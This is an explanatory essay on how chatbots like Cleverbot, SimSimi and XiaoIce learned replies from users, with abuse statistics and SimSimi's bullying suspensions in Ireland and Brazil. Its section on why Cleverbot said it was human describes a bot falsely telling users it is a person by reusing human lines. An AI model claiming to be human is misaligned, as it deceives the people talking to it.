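# What chatbots built from user conversations showed about inheriting values from a crowd

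## How a chatbot can be built from other people's conversations

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in writing. Programmers have made them since the 1960s, and have always had to find a way for the program to reply to whatever people type. One solution is to reuse other people's replies. With enough conversations on file, somebody has probably already answered a remark much like the new one, and the program can use that answer again.

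Cleverbot, SimSimi, XiaoIce and Iruda worked largely this way, and Microsoft's Tay drew at least partly on public data. Their makers wanted bots that people would enjoy talking to, and to a surprising extent they succeeded. But a program that repeats what people have said will repeat their contempt for others along with their jokes and courtesies. These systems are therefore an early record of what a machine picks up from a crowd. The same question now arises for large language models, which learn from what people write and then from how people rate their answers.

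### Rules, retrieval and generation

The oldest method is to write the replies by hand. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords listed in a small dictionary. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into pieces, and a matching rule puts some of the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "I am very unhappy these days", the program matches "I am", keeps the rest, and prints "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" It would do the same with any words after "I am", because the procedure doesn't depend on their meaning. When the program finds no keyword, it uses an empty remark or something it stored earlier in the conversation.

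Weizenbaum wrote rules for ELIZA that imitate a psychotherapist because patients assume a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users therefore supplied much of ELIZA's apparent understanding themselves.

ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, used the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* counts roughly 41,000 pairs of pattern and reply, against about 200 in ELIZA. A human "botmaster" reads the logs, looks for remarks that have no specific reply yet, and writes one, starting with the most common. Users therefore influenced which questions needed an answer, but the botmaster decided what the answer should be. When a user asks whether President Clinton should be impeached, ALICE replies that it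 depends what you mean by "thinking", an evasion somebody had written in advance for a set of related questions.

Years before Tay, Wallace considered letting a bot learn directly from its users and thought it was a bad idea. He believed people were "simply too untrustworthy" in what they would teach it, and many were already trying to sabotage ALICE with false information. He thought an editor would always have to sort the good material from the bad.

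A retrieval-based chatbot picks its replies from a reply database, a large store of lines that people have written, rather than composing them. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, compare the procedure to a web search. The program treats the user's message as a query, finds similar messages in the store, and returns what people said in reply to those. This means nobody has to foresee the user's question, but most of the replies go unchecked unless the operator (the company or person running the bot) builds a filter for them.

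A generative model writes its reply one word at a time, producing a likely first word, then a likely second word given the first, and so on. Training adjusts the model on a great many conversations until it gives high probability to the words that actually came next. It can therefore respond to a remark that has no close match in those conversations, perhaps with a sentence nobody has ever typed.

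ELIZA, Cleverbot and a neural network trained on Cleverbot's logs produce their answers to "How are you?" in different ways. ELIZA finds the keyword "how" and gives the first stock reply filed under it, "Why do you ask", which Weizenbaum wrote himself. Cleverbot looks through past conversations. Its creator, Rollo Carpenter, explains in Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* that tens of thousands of people may have answered the question before, and that the program has to pick the most suitable of their answers. If it picks "fine, bored at work", it is repeating what one person said about themselves. The generative example comes from *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), in which Carpenter's company, Existor, reports training a small neural network on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's logs. When asked "how are you today?", the network answered "good." It generated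 that reply because it was probable given what thousands of people had said, rather than taking it from any one person.

Existor's experiment is useful for comparing retrieval with generation because both drew on the same conversations. The network generated replies instead of copying lines, but its replies still reflected the people it had learned from. When told "you are a rnn" (a recurrent neural network, which it was), it replied "no i'm not." Its next most probable answer was "my name is cleverbot." Presumably people who chat online deny being machines far more often than they admit it, and a model of their conversations will do the same.

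A chatbot can retrieve stored replies from past conversations or generate new ones with a model trained on them. Retrieval can repeat one person's line intact, however odd, cruel or private, whereas a generative model tends towards what many people say. A generative model also doesn't speak as any one person, so it can contradict itself. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simple generative bot that says it is 16 and then, when the user asks again in slightly different words, says it is 18. Offensive replies are also harder to remove from a generative model. An operator can find and delete an offensive line in a reply database, but in a generative model the tendency to produce one is often spread through the whole network.

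### The systems and the "pre-neural" label

Carpenter had the basic idea for Cleverbot in 1982 and put a version online under the name Jabberwacky in 1996, according to Existor (1997, according to Live Science). It became Cleverbot in 2006. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that lets users teach it replies, dates from 2002. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014 and Tay, on Twitter and two messaging services, on 23 March 2016. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda in December 2020.

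XiaoIce began by only retrieving stored lines that people had written, but in August 2017 Microsoft added a neural generator that composed new replies, so "pre-neural" is the wrong label for it. A ranker scored the retrieved and generated replies together and decided which could be sent, relying partly on neural networks to judge how well each one fitted the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues tested what the generator contributed by having three human judges rate replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it forward). Retrieval alone averaged 0.87. The generator alone averaged 0.40, with two thirds of its replies rated 0. Together they averaged 1.09. At that stage, sentences taken from existing conversations still worked much better than sentences a network made up, and the generator helped mainly on subjects where the database had nothing suitable. The advantage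 has since shifted entirely to generation, but the two methods ran side by side for years in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Microsoft never published Tay's design, so the bot cannot be classified with any confidence. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that the company had not specified the kind of AI involved. Microsoft said only that it had mined "relevant public data" and combined AI with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Accounts of Tay as a pure retrieval bot, or as a neural network that learned from whatever Twitter users sent it, go beyond what Microsoft disclosed.

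### What people type, what they reward and what they would endorse

The claim that such a chatbot "inherits the values of its users" is ambiguous, because users show their values in several ways that do not always agree. Here, "crowd values" means the attitudes that people express or reward when a system learns from their words or ratings. People may not stand by all of those attitudes.

What people type is the most plentiful evidence and the hardest to interpret. Existor regards the human side of its logs as almost entirely reliable for machine learning because, even when some visitors swear at Cleverbot, flirt with it or type nonsense, a human being really did say those things at that point in a conversation. The logs are an excellent record of behaviour but a much weaker record of belief, since a person may type an insult out of boredom or to see what the machine will do.

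People reward a chatbot by responding to it favourably, whether they press a thumbs-up button or just keep talking. XiaoIce's designers used continued talking as the basis for their main measure of success, conversation-turns per session (CPS), which is the average number of exchanges in one sitting. People can only reward replies that the system shows them.

People endorse something on reflection if they would still approve of it after thinking through the consequences, perhaps with other people in mind. This is probably closest to what most of us mean by someone's values, but chat logs hardly record it.

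A conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce shows how much the three can differ. A user first tells XiaoIce that it is stupid, and soon adds that it is shameless. "Not as shameless as you," XiaoIce replies. The user seems delighted, stays for some thirty turns, and towards the end writes, "I think I am falling in love with you."

A new chatbot that learned from what the user typed in this exchange would pick up "you are stupid" as a reasonable greeting. If it learned instead from what the user rewarded, it would pick up the cheeky retort, because that kept the conversation going. But if someone asked the user a day later how a chatbot ought to talk to strangers, the user might well reject both. Insults are a poor greeting, and a retort that amuses one person in a teasing mood could hurt another who is in distress. The user might want a bot that can tell teasing from distress, which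 it would not have learned from the typed words or the length of the chat.

XiaoIce's designers knew that what the system was rewarded for could differ from what people would endorse. They counted longer conversations as better, but limited each session to 30 minutes for the sake of users' health. They also wrote that XiaoIce can suggest going to bed if someone tries to start a long chat at two in the morning. Both features relied on the operator's own view of what was good for users, though that view may have been right.

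### From borrowed words to ratings

Today's language models are generative, and they learn from far more human writing than Cleverbot did. Most are then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The judges are often paid raters who follow written instructions, but companies can also draw on user feedback, such as thumbs up or down, emoji reactions, or whether someone kept chatting.

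Developers used this kind of user feedback before RLHF became well known. To train the part of XiaoIce that comments on photographs, Zhou and colleagues automatically rated comments by how often users followed up on them. Those users did not write the comments that scored well, and probably didn't know they were rating anything.

People can shape a chatbot by supplying its words or by approving of its answers, and different people may do each. With hand-written rules, it is fairly clear whose attitudes the chatbot reflects: those of Weizenbaum, or of Wallace and the volunteers who helped with ALICE. With retrieval, the attitudes come from whoever wrote the stored lines, minus whatever the operator filtered out. With generation, they come from a blend of everyone in the training data, weighted by how much each person wrote. With ratings, they come from the people who judged the answers, clicked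 on them or kept chatting. "The crowd" is a loose name for all of these groups. For Cleverbot and its relatives, the attitudes depend largely on who chose to talk to a chatbot and what they felt like typing.

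## Who talked to the bots and what they typed

The values a chatbot picks up from a crowd depend first on who talks to it, before any programmer has chosen or deleted a line. Most people never talk to it. Those who do may treat a machine as they would never treat a person, and some type far more than others.

### Cleverbot's visitors

In January 2016 Existor published a year's audience figures for Cleverbot and its sister sites, including Evie and Boibot, two versions with an animated face. Over the year, 41.8 million distinct visitors made 69.1 million visits, lasting about 12 minutes on average. In September 2015 over 60% of the visitors were aged 18 to 24, and 55% were female. Existor thought the female majority was perhaps the opposite of what people would expect of a bot.

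The age figure came from Google Analytics, which estimates who visits a website but did not measure anyone under 18, so the 60% is a share of adults only. Existor suspected that minors were a significant proportion of its visitors. If so, the real audience was younger still. Existor also mentions that some of the most popular YouTubers, including PewDiePie, filmed themselves talking to its bots, often in zany ways. Presumably many of their young viewers then tried the same thing.

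Most of these people did not write in English. Existor's estimate for September 2015 was 28.7% English, 28.6% Spanish, 8.2% German, 7.5% Italian, 6.1% Romanian, 5.3% Polish and 3.9% Hungarian, though the company thought English made up a larger share of its full store of conversations. Cleverbot looks for past lines that resemble the current conversation, so someone writing in Hungarian probably got replies written mostly by other Hungarian speakers. In effect, Cleverbot drew on several crowds, some much smaller than others.

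### How much the heaviest users contributed

Visitor statistics count everyone equally, but a program that stores what people type stores more text from people who type more. Existor reports 2.04 billion "page views/interactions" for the year, where an interaction is one remark by the bot and the user's reply, and says that 2.8 million conversations lasted at least 100 interactions. If each of those conversations was one session, they made up about 4% of the 69.1 million sessions. They contained at least 280 million interactions, or 14% of the total.

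This is a minimum, because it ignores everything after the 100th interaction. About 475,000 conversations reached a 200th interaction, and 67,000 reached a 400th. Counting those extra interactions brings the total to about 341 million, or 17%.

The categories match only roughly, because one session can contain several conversations and the 2.04 billion may include page views in which nobody typed anything. A comparison by time avoids this problem. About 10% of sessions lasted more than 30 minutes, and they must have taken up at least a quarter of the 14 million hours spent on the sites. Each return visit would count as a new session, so the people who returned most often probably supplied a larger share than any of these figures suggest.

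The conversations that Existor kept were similarly uneven in length. They averaged 45 interactions, but the company estimated the median at 23. Existor's rules for choosing which lines the bot could use also favoured longer conversations, which gave talkative users still more weight.

De Angeli and Carpenter (2005), in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, mention an extreme case: a user of Jabberwacky, the bot that became Cleverbot, who chatted for seven hours without a break and typed just under 1,000 "good-quality entries". That is about as much as 24 average users typed in the conversations they studied. Nothing was wrong with the contribution, but it was a lot of material from someone unusually interested in talking to a chatbot.

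### One day of Jabberwacky conversations

Carpenter and De Angeli, a researcher at the University of Manchester, wanted to know how people behaved towards Jabberwacky when no experimenter was watching. They took the log for Monday 22 November 2004, which recorded 716 visits to the chat page, and deleted 200 entries that contained no conversation. From the rest they selected all 103 conversations in which the user typed more than 20 inputs and a random sample of shorter ones, 146 in total. They then excluded ten that were mainly in languages other than English, leaving 136.

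To analyse what users typed, the researchers reduced each word to its stem, so that "talk", "talked" and "talking" counted as one item. This gave 2,625 stems. They kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives that users had typed about ten times or more, leaving out auxiliaries such as "have" or "would". Of the 147 remaining stems, about 10% were insulting or offensive.

The 10% therefore refers to about 15 entries in a list of common words. Tysome, reporting the research for *Times Higher Education* in 2006, misread it to mean that one word in ten was abusive. The most common swear word appeared 70 times, compared with 86 times for "love" and 1,751 for "you".

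De Angeli and Carpenter were more surprised by how often people wanted to talk about sex. In 14 conversations the main subject was hard-core sex and pornography, usually with harsh abuse. They report this as 11% of the English conversations, though 14 out of 136 is closer to 10%. Jabberwacky could not respond in kind because its makers had excluded the subject from its knowledge, and the researchers compare the results to "dirty soliloquies". When one user proposed sex, the bot asked whether they wanted to debate it philosophically. The user said no and repeated the proposal.

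The 14 conversations that were mainly about sex averaged ten turns, against 41 user inputs for the whole sample. With an average that low, at most six of them can have gone past 20 inputs, so at least eight must have come from the 43 short conversations. The researchers had included every long conversation but only about a tenth of the roughly 400 short ones, so the true share of visits that were mainly about sex was probably higher than 11%. Their share of the text was much lower, at about 140 inputs out of roughly 5,600, or 2.5%. That day's log therefore included many people who wanted to talk about sex, but a bot learning from it would have got most of its material from longer conversations with people who wanted something else.

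*I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) reports the same two figures for Jabberwacky: abusive language in 10% of stems and hard-core sex in about 11% of the sample. The two papers probably draw on the same conversations. If so, both rest on a single day of traffic, and neither independently confirms the other.

Neither figure shows whether people are ruder to a chatbot than to one another. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), in *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 100 conversations with Cleverbot to 100 instant-messaging conversations between people. People sent Cleverbot more messages, but shorter ones, with a narrower vocabulary and more profanity. Conversations with a chatbot are therefore a poor sample of how people talk to each other, and the people who choose to have them may also be unrepresentative.

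### Why the abuse rates differ

Researchers have since measured abuse of other chatbots. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States for abusive keywords. For *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) studied a bot they had entered in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for users of Amazon's voice assistant.

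Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, recruited eight gender studies students to label messages sent to Alana v2 (another Alexa Prize bot), a public web version of ELIZA, and CarbonBot, which tries to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights. Fišer and Erjavec (2018), in *Chatbot abuse*, had already analysed that ELIZA's log of 5.7 million exchanges from 2002 to 2007.

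| Researchers | Chatbot | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cercas Curry and Rieser | Unnamed, US customers | Share of the corpus containing abuse, by keyword search | About 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Alexa Prize bot | Conversations with some offensiveness | More than 10% |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | Alana v2 | Labels marking a message as abusive | 27.2% |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | ELIZA | Labels marking a message as abusive | 21.2% |
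| Cercas Curry and colleagues | CarbonBot | Labels marking a message as abusive | 6.7% |
| Fišer and Erjavec | ELIZA | Swearing and abuse among the 100 most distinctive words | 46 of 100 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the bots' users, because the researchers counted different things. If someone sends a bot 40 messages and one is an insult, that is one offensive conversation out of one when counting conversations, as Li and colleagues did, but 2.5% when counting messages. Fišer and Erjavec looked for words that were far more common in ELIZA's log than in a large collection of English web pages, and such words can still be fairly rare in the log. Even the researchers sometimes compare unlike figures. Cercas Curry and Rieser treat De Angeli and Brahnam's 11% as a higher level of abuse than their own 5%, but the 11% is the share of the sample about hard-core sex.

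The two highest percentages also come from samples that Cercas Curry and colleagues deliberately enriched with abuse, so that they had enough examples to test software for detecting it. For Alana v2 and ELIZA, they grouped conversations by the share of their sentences containing words from lists of profanity and hate speech, from none up to a quarter, and drew messages from each group. CarbonBot had so few conversations that the researchers labelled them all, and they attribute its lower figure to this difference in sampling. Of the three percentages, only CarbonBot's 6.7% is close to an ordinary rate, and few people would visit a seller of carbon offsets for entertainment.

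It is also unclear what counts as abuse. The students could mark a message as mildly abusive if it was merely impolite, and they often disagreed. Only 20% of all their labels were abusive, but 27% of the messages received at least one abusive label. A keyword search can flag a swear word used for emphasis as abuse, and it would miss "can i be your lover?", which contains no offensive word.

Some of the variation probably comes from the bots. Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two, while ELIZA and CarbonBot received more insults to their intelligence. This fits the idea that people respond to the character an operator gives a bot. But Alana's users spoke aloud, while users of the other two typed, and the three systems had different purposes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gender.

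These findings don't give a single abuse rate, but even a low rate would matter for a bot that learns from its users. Cleverbot was collecting 4 to 7 million interactions a day when Existor published its figures. If 1% of them were abusive, the bot would have collected 40,000 to 70,000 abusive interactions a day.

### Whether the logs reveal what people are really like

People may show their true selves when they are anonymous and nobody is watching, and De Angeli and Carpenter (2005) provide some support for this. Abuse was milder and less frequent in an earlier study, in which De Angeli and other colleagues asked people to talk to a chatbot for a week and hand in their logs. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that people behave better in such studies because they know researchers are observing them. The abuse also follows a pattern, with sexual harassment the most common type in *ConvAbuse*,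 at about 40%, followed by sexism at 19%. People who use a sexist insult to annoy a machine have learned it somewhere and are presumably at ease using it.

People who are courteous at work and foul to a chatbot in private are not necessarily more genuine with the chatbot. In *The online disinhibition effect*, Suler (2004) attributed people's willingness to say things online that they wouldn't say in person to anonymity, invisibility and a weaker sense of authority, among other causes. He argued that people in these conditions shift to a different set of feelings and thoughts from the one they have face to face, rather than revealing a "true self".

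Many users also seem to have been trying to find out what they were talking to. De Angeli and Brahnam describe users who persistently needed to establish who was the human and who was the machine, and who were curious about what the bot could do. The insults that De Angeli and Carpenter reproduce often come at such moments. Users called Jabberwacky a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself. They called it stupid, dumb or an idiot mainly to stress that it was artificial.

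De Angeli and Carpenter go further and propose that talking to a machine makes people identify with other humans against an outsider. One user, for instance, ordered Jabberwacky to give its name and called it a slave. They argue that if users see themselves as masters, abuse is normal behaviour in that setting rather than antisocial. This is an interpretation of transcripts, as the researchers did not interview the users. It also does not fit everyone. De Angeli told Tysome that some people seemed to feel that machines "need to be put in their place", but others treated the bot with compassion, like a new friend.

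Other explanations for the abuse are less dramatic. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, describes a user who kept up a long pornographic conversation although Jabberwacky neither joined in nor provoked it, and concludes that the user had turned the bot into a toy. Wallis (2008), in *Revisiting the DARPA communicator data using conversation analysis*, assumes that people swear at a computer to punish it for failing, and uses swear words to locate the failures. Fišer and Erjavec similarly blame the "stupidity of program" for the abuse of ELIZA. On this account, the amount of swearing in a log depends partly on how bad the software is.

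Li and colleagues have the best evidence that the situation affects what users type, because they varied the bot's behaviour. Over three months in 2020, their bot answered offensive messages with one of several scripted strategies. When it said only that it would rather not talk about that, 92% of users offended again. When it added a question on a new subject, such as who the user's favourite musician was, 47% did. When it asked users why they had said it, 95% did.

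A question about musicians stopped many people from continuing the abuse, which suggests that the abuse did not simply express a settled hostility. The experiment cannot show what they believed, because a change of subject can keep people from voicing an attitude without changing it. But whether a user typed a second insult depended heavily on what the bot had just said, and another bot would have produced a different log from the same people, so a log of such conversations is hard to use as evidence of character.

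The logs would also give a distorted picture of prejudice. Cercas Curry and colleagues found that 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself. The typical abusive line in these logs is an insult or a sexual remark. Attacks on people's origins, disabilities or sexual orientation made up less than 1% of the labels, though they are common on Twitter.

A bot that reuses such lines says them to a person. Jabberwacky did this even though its makers had filtered out most of the abuse. De Angeli and Carpenter note that it often accused its users of being robots, because so many of them had called it one. When one user invited it to dinner, it answered, "You are a computer you can't walk!!!"

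## How Cleverbot and SimSimi turned past conversations into replies

Jabberwacky probably got its remark about walking from another user, and it kept collecting lines this way after it became Cleverbot. SimSimi also answers with lines from its users, but they enter those lines knowing that the bot will send them to other people.

### Cleverbot's loop

Existor explains the method by imagining the program's first conversation. The database is empty, so the program waits for the user, who types "hello". The program stores "hello" as a good way to begin a conversation, then sends "hello" back because it has no other line.

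In Existor's example, the user types "how are you?" The program stores this as a reply to "hello", because "hello" was the last thing it sent. It then compares the whole conversation so far with what it has stored. It can only choose between "hello" and "how are you?", and it sends "how are you?"

So far the bot can only repeat what users have typed, but if it asks "how are you?", the user will probably answer. If they type "fine thanks", the program stores that as a reply to the question and may give it to the next person who asks. The program collects answers by putting one user's questions to another. Engineers call this online learning, which means updating a system from its users' messages while it is running.

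Once the database has millions of rows, choosing among them is hard. Cleverbot looks for the stored conversations that overlap most with the current one, using string similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are as sequences of characters. Existor has not published its formula, but a simple version would count the characters you have to add, remove or change to turn one line into the other. By that count, "are you a robot?" is four characters away from "are you not a robot?" (three letters and a space). Turning "are you a robot?" into "is this a machine?" means replacing most of the line, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

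Cleverbot's measure is surely better than this. It compares whole lines, millions of times for every reply, and takes the earlier conversation into account. But it still compares text with text, and Existor's description of the method mentions no representation of what a robot is or whether Cleverbot is one.

Live Science reported that Cleverbot's public website searched the database three times before each reply, while the competition version searched it 42 times. At one contest, 59% of the people who talked to the competition version took it for a human, which is less surprising given that humans had written its lines.

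### Why Cleverbot said it was human

When a user asks the bot, "Are you a robot?", the program stores the question as a reply to whatever the bot had just said, and later sends it to another user. That person truthfully answers, "No, I'm human," and the program stores this answer as a reply to "Are you a robot?" When a third person asks the bot the same question, the stored answer is an excellent match, so the bot sends it.

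Nobody at Existor had to program Cleverbot to deceive anyone. The person who typed that they were not a bot was telling the truth, but the sentence became false when the program reused it, because "I" now referred to software. The same thing happens when people state their name, age, job or anything else about themselves. Cleverbot has no name or preferences of its own, only those of the many people whose lines it sends, so it can seem to have a poor memory for them, as Existor concedes.

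The denial is therefore weak evidence of the crowd's values. It shows only that Cleverbot's users were human, not what they thought of robots. A line such as "I hate robots" would be better evidence.

### The arithmetic of contradiction

When asked "Are you a robot?", some people play along and say yes. Suppose the program finds ten stored replies that match the current conversation equally well, and six are "I'm human" and four are "I'm a robot". If it picks one at random each time, it will answer "I'm human" about 60% of the time and "I'm a robot" about 40% of the time.

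If a user asks twice and the program draws from the same ten replies both times, it can answer "human" and then "robot", or "robot" and then "human". Each sequence has a chance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the chance of a contradiction is 48%. If the user asks five times, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 91%.

More generally, if a share *p* of the matching replies say one thing and the rest say the opposite, asking twice produces contradictory answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 50%, when the replies divide evenly, and falls to 9.5% with a 95-to-5 split. A bot that picks at random will therefore seem to have firm views on whatever its users agree about. Users presumably agree strongly that they are human, so the bot would be especially consistent in falsely claiming to be human.

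A program could avoid the contradictions by always using the best match. The ten matches in this example are equally good, so it would also need a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the oldest. It would then give the same answer whenever the same conversation came up, but that answer would come from one person. If the oldest reply were "I'm a robot", every user would get it, even though most people had said the opposite. Random choice at least preserves the proportions of answers in the crowd.

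Existor says Cleverbot looks for the best solution available, which is closer to the second method. Existor does not explain how Cleverbot chooses between equally good replies.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Always taking the best match makes a bot consistent only when the conversation is the same. Suppose the database contains these three rows, which are invented but typical of what the loop would collect:

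| What the bot had sent | What a user replied |
|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | No, I'm human. |
| Are you a bot? | Yes, and so are you. |
| Are you human? | Of course not. |

Someone who asks "Are you a robot?" is told no, but leaving out two letters can change the answer to yes. Each reply is the best match for the question as typed, so a better search would only find the same replies more reliably. The replies conflict because three different people wrote them, and the program never checks whether they could all be true of one speaker.

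Cleverbot may answer the same question differently the second time, because it compares the whole conversation with past ones, and the conversation now includes the first question and its answer. The closest match may be one in which the bot repeated the question and an irritated person replied, "I already told you." If Cleverbot reused that reply, it would seem to remember being asked before, although it would only be repeating what that person said.

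People also choose their words to suit the question and the company, but an opinion, in the ordinary sense, stays the same when the wording or the listener changes. Someone who believes in God will usually still believe in God when a friend rephrases the question. Cleverbot starts a new search for every reply, so its answers don't have to stay consistent in this way.

The search also tends to make the bot reply in the user's own manner. When someone types insults, their conversation overlaps most with earlier ones in which the bot had sent insults, and the program answers with what a person said next. People often reply to insults with insults and to friendly remarks with friendly ones. Existor considers this part of the appeal. It writes that people get a conversation "in tune with the way they want to talk" and that Cleverbot largely reflects whoever is talking to it.

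That makes the bot a poor way to learn what its users as a group believe. If a religious visitor and a joking atheist each ask it about God, both may get answers that suit them and conclude that the crowd agrees with them.

The Cornell Creative Machines Lab had Cleverbot talk to itself by filming two animated avatars that both got their lines from the program. Each avatar's line became the context for the other's next search. Existor reports that after some pleasantries they ended up in a religious debate. Both sides of the argument came from one program and one database, so neither can be treated as Cleverbot's own position. In normal use, Existor has rules to stop bots from talking to Cleverbot or adding to its database. Without them, the program could store its own output as though a person had said it.

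### What Existor kept out of the replies

Cleverbot drew its replies from only a fraction of what people had typed. Existor estimated in January 2016 that the program had taken part in 7 or 8 billion interactions since 1996. The company had kept about 1.4 billion of them, and Cleverbot was using 279 million to produce its replies, about one in five of those kept and 3% to 4% of the total.

Existor left lines out partly for practical reasons. Comparing a conversation with hundreds of millions of rows for every reply takes fast servers, and even 279 million required a lot of optimisation. Existor also preferred longer lines that were not repetitive. It mentions "social and moral" considerations too, and its rules largely banned swearing and explicit references to sex. The company does not say how many lines it left out for each reason, so these figures don't show that four fifths of what people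 typed was obscene. Much of the active material was also older than the company's practice of storing everything, so in 2016 Cleverbot was often answering with words that people had typed years before.

Much of the filtering checked lines against lists of banned strings that staff had compiled by hand. Such a list can catch swear words but misses contempt in polite language, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote." The filter mostly changed the bot's vocabulary and would have had much less effect on attitudes that people expressed without swearing.

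The lists were also fuller in English than in most other languages, although well over half of Cleverbot's visitors used another language. A Hungarian or Romanian speaker probably talked to a less filtered bot than an English speaker did. Existor doesn't report how often unwanted lines got through in any language, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Cleverbot also had very few past replies to choose from in some languages. It could not handle the Greek alphabet properly until late 2014, and then had to collect Greek almost from nothing. By October 2015 it had about 40,000 active rows in Greek, against 258 million in the Latin alphabet. Conversations in the active database averaged 33 interactions, so the Greek rows were equivalent to roughly 1,200 average conversations, and a few hundred talkative people could have written most of what Cleverbot said in Greek.

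### Teaching SimSimi

SimSimi, from the studio ISMaker, appears as a plump yellow ball and takes its name from a Korean word for being bored. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) reports that users had to open a separate form to teach SimSimi, which did not learn automatically from conversations.

A user teaches SimSimi by entering a question and the answer it should give. If SimSimi has no answer, it asks the user to supply one. Chin, Baek and colleagues write in *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (2025) that people can teach it whatever they want to hear or believe to be correct. By then, its database held more than 115 million of these pairs, and more than 400 million users had talked to it.

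According to The Next Web, SimSimi picks a stored response at random, whereas Chin and colleagues write that it searches for the most appropriate one. Both accounts could be right if the program first finds the taught question closest to the user's message and then picks at random among the answers to it.

A line taught to SimSimi is better evidence of what somebody intended than a line Cleverbot stored from a conversation. A person who types "I hate you" to Cleverbot is talking to Cleverbot and may never think about how it will reuse the words, while a person who teaches SimSimi to answer "hello" with "I hate you" has decided what a stranger will hear. But the teacher may not mean the line. In its App Store description, SimSimi Inc. tells users who fear that the bot can see them through the camera that it cannot, and that somebody taught it a sentence like "I'm watching you" to embarrass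 others.

A single teacher also has far more influence over some questions than others. Suppose SimSimi has 9,999 answers to "hello", and somebody adds a nasty one. If the program picks at random, users will see it about once in 10,000 greetings. But if nobody has taught it anything about a particular girl's name, the first person to do so supplies every answer. If that person teaches it one nasty answer, her friends would have to find out about it and then teach nine kind ones to bring it down to one reply in ten.

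### Politicians in Thailand, classmates in Ireland

In early 2012 SimSimi became a craze in Thailand. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reports that the chatbot often made offensive remarks when users typed certain names, particularly politicians' names. The culture minister, Sukumol Kunplome, said the technology ministry would ask the developer to remove rude or inappropriate comments. PRI (2012) reported that the developer had agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them.

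The technology minister, Anudith Nakornthap, warned that users who posted libellous remarks online could face prosecution even if the chatbot had generated them. His warning covered the person who shared a remark but not whoever had taught it to the chatbot. Besides objecting to the swearing, Sukumol complained that the app's popularity showed family ties were weakening, as quoted in *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (Saiyasombut, 2012).

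Some reports said Thailand had banned SimSimi, and IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* repeated in 2017 that it had reportedly done so. The Nation and Saiyasombut quote ministers who mentioned deleting words and prosecuting users, but not a ban. A suspension in Thailand is therefore less certain than the later suspensions in Ireland and Brazil.

In March 2017 SimSimi was the most downloaded app in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. Schoolchildren had discovered that they could teach it to say things about each other. Cliona Curley of the children's charity CyberSafe Ireland explained in TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* that if the app did not recognise a name, anyone could attach a phrase to that name, and everyone who then typed the name would see the phrase.

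Catherine Flanagan, a teacher in Dublin, says in the BBC's *SimSimi* that primary school pupils typed in their own names and could not understand where the replies came from. Insulting replies called them fat or ugly, and some concerned things that perhaps only the children knew about each other. Her 15-year-old son said that the answers to a friend's name were inside jokes at first, but within a couple of days something mean came up every time he looked, and nobody could tell who had written it.

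A few people at the child's school wrote these lines, and the bot did not show who they were. The child saw a verdict from a chatbot whose replies were supposed to reflect what people in general thought, when a classmate may have written it.

The program also had no way to restrict a taught answer to the person it was about. When a reporter for IBTimes UK entered the name Emily, the app returned a sexual insult and added that she needed to improve her grades "big time". Somebody had presumably written this about a particular schoolgirl, but any Emily who entered her own name could have received it.

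The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) dates SimSimi's suspension in Ireland to 29 March 2017. From then on, the app answered Irish users with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". Liam Challenor, of an anti-bullying centre at Dublin City University, told the Wexford Echo (2017) that the app followed this message with varying quotations, often about being nice to one another. Children in Northern Ireland could still use the app, and schools and police there warned parents about it.

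The developer's general defence was that it had not written the insults. The City quotes the app's Windows store description, which says that SimSimi's words are "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer" and blames abusers for the nasty ones. Users do seem to have written the insults, but the developer had chosen to let anyone teach the bot about a named person anonymously and to show the result to strangers. It was also slow to repair the damage. One mother told TheJournal.ie that the company had said it would need 15 days to deal with her complaint about vile comments on her daughter, though it offered her three other ways to get the words deleted.

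The developer also suspended SimSimi in Brazil in April 2018, after complaints that it had sent children sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. The company called the suspension inevitable, saying the app had had a significant negative effect on Brazilian society in the preceding days.

### SimSimi's filters and its kinder answers

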